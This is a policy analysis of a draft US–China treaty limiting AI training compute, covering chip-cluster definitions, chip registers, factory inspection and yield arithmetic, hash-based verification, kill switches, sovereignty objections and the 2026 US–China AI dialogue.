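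Countries that joined the proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A Coalition Technical Body would manage the checks under an Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China.

The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, and the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. According to its commentary, no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, so the draft relies mainly on its definition of a "covered chip cluster". This is any set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which is a total TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits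 per second in total, or work together over a network.

This definition copes well with unfamiliar hardware because no chip is too slow to count. IBM's NorthPole falls outside the American definition, but a full rack of 288 cards has a TPP of about 460,000 and would be a covered cluster. For Huawei's chips the memory limit matters more. The company announced 128 gigabytes for the 950PR, so:

By speed: 253,184 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 32 chips
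By memory: 1,280 ÷ 128 = 10 chips

An eleventh chip would bring the group under the treaty even though its speed is only about a third of the limit.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. With 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
10²⁴ operations would take 100 times as long, or about two years

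An unregistered group could therefore carry out small training runs, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. The commentary acknowledges, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, that smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, which would stop an owner from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere.

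A large data centre could stay where it is, and private owners would keep their chips. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Under the commentary's ambitious timetable, governments would locate large sites within days or weeks, but they may have to build more data-centre space before they can move the smaller clusters. The commentary also includes an alternative timetable, which covers sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That order would suit inspectors, who could start with the most conspicuous sites and reach sites like the one DeepSeek plans in the second stage, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide small clusters.

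### Stopping production that nobody can track

Under the draft, inspectors would track new chips from the manufacture of HBM and logic dies, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared cluster. A factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved its arrangements. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to keep countries from stockpiling them for use after leaving the treaty.

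Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt feasible because so few factories can make frontier AI chips. They point to TSMC, ASML and the three big HBM makers, but Huawei's current production does not depend on these companies in the same way. China's own supply chain is also concentrated, however, since SMIC is its leading foundry and few Chinese firms can even attempt to make HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would already be searching for. That may be true of a new factory, but a known one could also make undeclared chips, and SMIC makes phone processors as well as accelerators.

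A halt would also depend on China's agreement, because no outside body can switch off SMIC's machines. Until China agreed, the rule would do no more to restrict Huawei than American export licensing does.

Taiwan is a further complication because TSMC's most important factories are there and China claims the island. The draft suggests copying the approach used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

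### Who could change the definitions

The draft has several procedures for changing its rules, and their speed differs greatly.

| Change | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical definitions and methods of checking | The technical body, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it | No deadline |
| Training thresholds, cluster size or limits on research, where delay poses a security risk | The technical body's Director-General | At once, for 30 days |
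| The same changes after 30 days | The Executive Council, by consensus | Before the 30 days end |
| The main text of the treaty | The Executive Council, by consensus | No deadline |

The Council has only two members, so consensus means that the United States and China both agree. Other countries could recommend an amendment but not vote on it, and it could take effect without their ratification. In theory this is much faster than the process under the chemical weapons treaty, which took 20 months to add the Novichoks, but either power could block a change that hurt its chipmakers.

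If a new chip made small clusters dangerous, the Director-General could use the emergency power to lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight the same day. But the emergency power does not cover the definition of an AI chip. If a company claimed that its new processor was not an AI chip, the Director-General would have to use the ordinary procedure to change the definition, and the company's government could veto the change.

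Another part of the draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which would prevent many new classes of hardware from appearing. The technical body decides which projects are forbidden and which only need monitoring. Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation would conflict with this rule, as would the plans of Nvidia and every start-up in the field.

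### Registers of clusters and registers of chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that would record chips and important components along the supply chain, from production and distribution to the organisations that use them. Sellers would check buyers' identities, and each transfer would add to a chain of custody. The draft treaty also tracks new chips, but the register that its member countries submit lists clusters.

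Records of the chips that factories ship and the chips that operators declare are most useful together, because inspectors could compare them. A gap would show that some chips were missing, but not where to look for them. Some of the missing chips might be held legally in groups too small to register, so the registry would also have to record sales of those chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit on training, and would let regulators act quickly on its advice. The panel could lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computing power than earlier models needed. This would give the panel a measurable reason for each change, whereas the draft treaty requires only that its two leading members agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues also think memory speed and the links between chips are too complex to trigger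 a rule, and would use them for secondary checks instead.

### What factory inspectors would count

An inspector at a chip factory would need to account for every wafer. Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers a month with room for 60 accelerator dies on each, and each finished chip uses one die. It declares that 40% of the dies work, when the true figure is 45%:

Declared: 600,000 × 0.40 = 240,000 chips
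Actual: 600,000 × 0.45 = 270,000 chips

The factory could divert 30,000 chips a month by recording them as scrap. If these chips were as fast as the 950PR, they would equal about 15,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejected dies and watch the factory destroy them. A factory has the most opportunity to cheat when its yields are low and unfamiliar to outsiders, as at SMIC.

Memory shipments provide a second way to count chips. If each chip needs four HBM stacks, 240,000 reported chips need 960,000 stacks. If the memory factory's records show that it shipped 1,080,000, the extra stacks are enough for 30,000 unreported chips. This check fails if the memory factory falsifies its records too. For Huawei's chips, the check could begin only once Huawei named its memory supplier.

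Inspectors might not have to enter the most sensitive rooms. The draft's commentary describes how the United States and the Soviet Union monitored former missile plants from outside under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at the gate could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Accelerators are much smaller than missiles and look like other chips, so inspectors would have to count sealed boxes and open a few at random. Equipment can do part of the work, as it does at nuclear sites, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

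### Checking declarations without learning trade secrets

Factory records contain valuable secrets, including yields, customers and production plans. The draft promises to protect commercial information, but it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The United States would therefore receive Huawei's records, and China would receive records from TSMC and Nvidia. A company could protect a secret only by keeping it out of the records.

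One way to do this would be to adapt the hashes that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for network traffic:

1. The factory gives each finished chip a serial number. It combines this with a secret random number and the buyer's name, and computes a hash.
2. Inspectors receive the list of hashes and check that its length matches the number of chips leaving the gate.
3. They later pick some hashes at random. For each one, the owner must reveal the record behind it and show them the chip.
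4. At data centres they work in the other direction, picking chips at random and asking for the matching entry.

The random number prevents a rival from recovering serial numbers by hashing guesses and looking for matches. Inspectors would learn the total output and the details of the sample, but not the full list of customers. The method would not hide yields, because anyone who counts the wafers going in and the chips coming out can calculate the yield. Each country would have to accept the other learning roughly how good its factories were.

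Hashes also don't help with a chip that never appeared on the list. Finding one would take gate counts, a whistleblower or an inspection of a suspected site. The draft seriously weakens the last option by requiring the Executive Council's consensus, which lets China and the United States each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council votes against it. The draft relies partly on each country's intelligence agencies to fill the gap. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still would not know whether the building contained chips.

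### Objections from governments and companies

The draft would limit national sovereignty more than most arms treaties do. Foreign inspectors would be present at data centres all the time. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, destroy or hand over its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Other members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

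In response, the commentary points out that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, and that American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already operate with government inspectors on site. Sensitive facilities could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic equipment. The commentary concedes that these precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures work. None of its examples is comparable to requiring a country to give up an industry if it leaves a treaty, which the commentary acknowledges goes beyond what treaties usually require.

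The draft's strongest controls on chips would probably be even less acceptable to China. The draft allows for features that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. To discourage withdrawal, the commentary also suggests kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Both countries would know about and hold these switches, unlike a secret American one. But the Chinese regulator objected to the H20 on much weaker grounds, and each country would worry that the other might use its switch in an unrelated crisis.

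Companies could keep making approved chips and running existing models, and according to the commentary, the American government would have to compensate owners whose property it took. The limits on production and chip design would still be expensive. Stopping chip research would also leave China at a strategic disadvantage, since Nvidia's B200 has about four and a half times the TPP of the 950PR. China might accept being permanently behind if neither side could use its best chips to train more powerful models, but it would have to trust the treaty to last.

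Countries that refused to join would, by default, be barred from buying AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the members tightened the rule. The draft assumes that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. This is plausible while so few places can make advanced chips. The restrictions would be harder to enforce against a country that already had many chips, or if more countries learned to make them.

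### What the US–China dialogue covers

The commentary concedes that there was no political will for such a treaty in 2025, and describes a gradual route towards one. The two governments would begin with joint statements and research on verification. They would then set up secure lines of communication and exchange confidential information about hardware and data centres, with limits on chips coming later.

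In September 2026, after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement calls them an "AI Dialogue", but both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions chips or verification.

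Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks could produce a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not comprehensive rules on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations allowed.

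In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control of them. In the reported remarks he also mentioned the incident channel, but not checks on chips. The governments have started on the communication part of the draft's sequence, but they have not announced any exchange of information about their chips or data centres.
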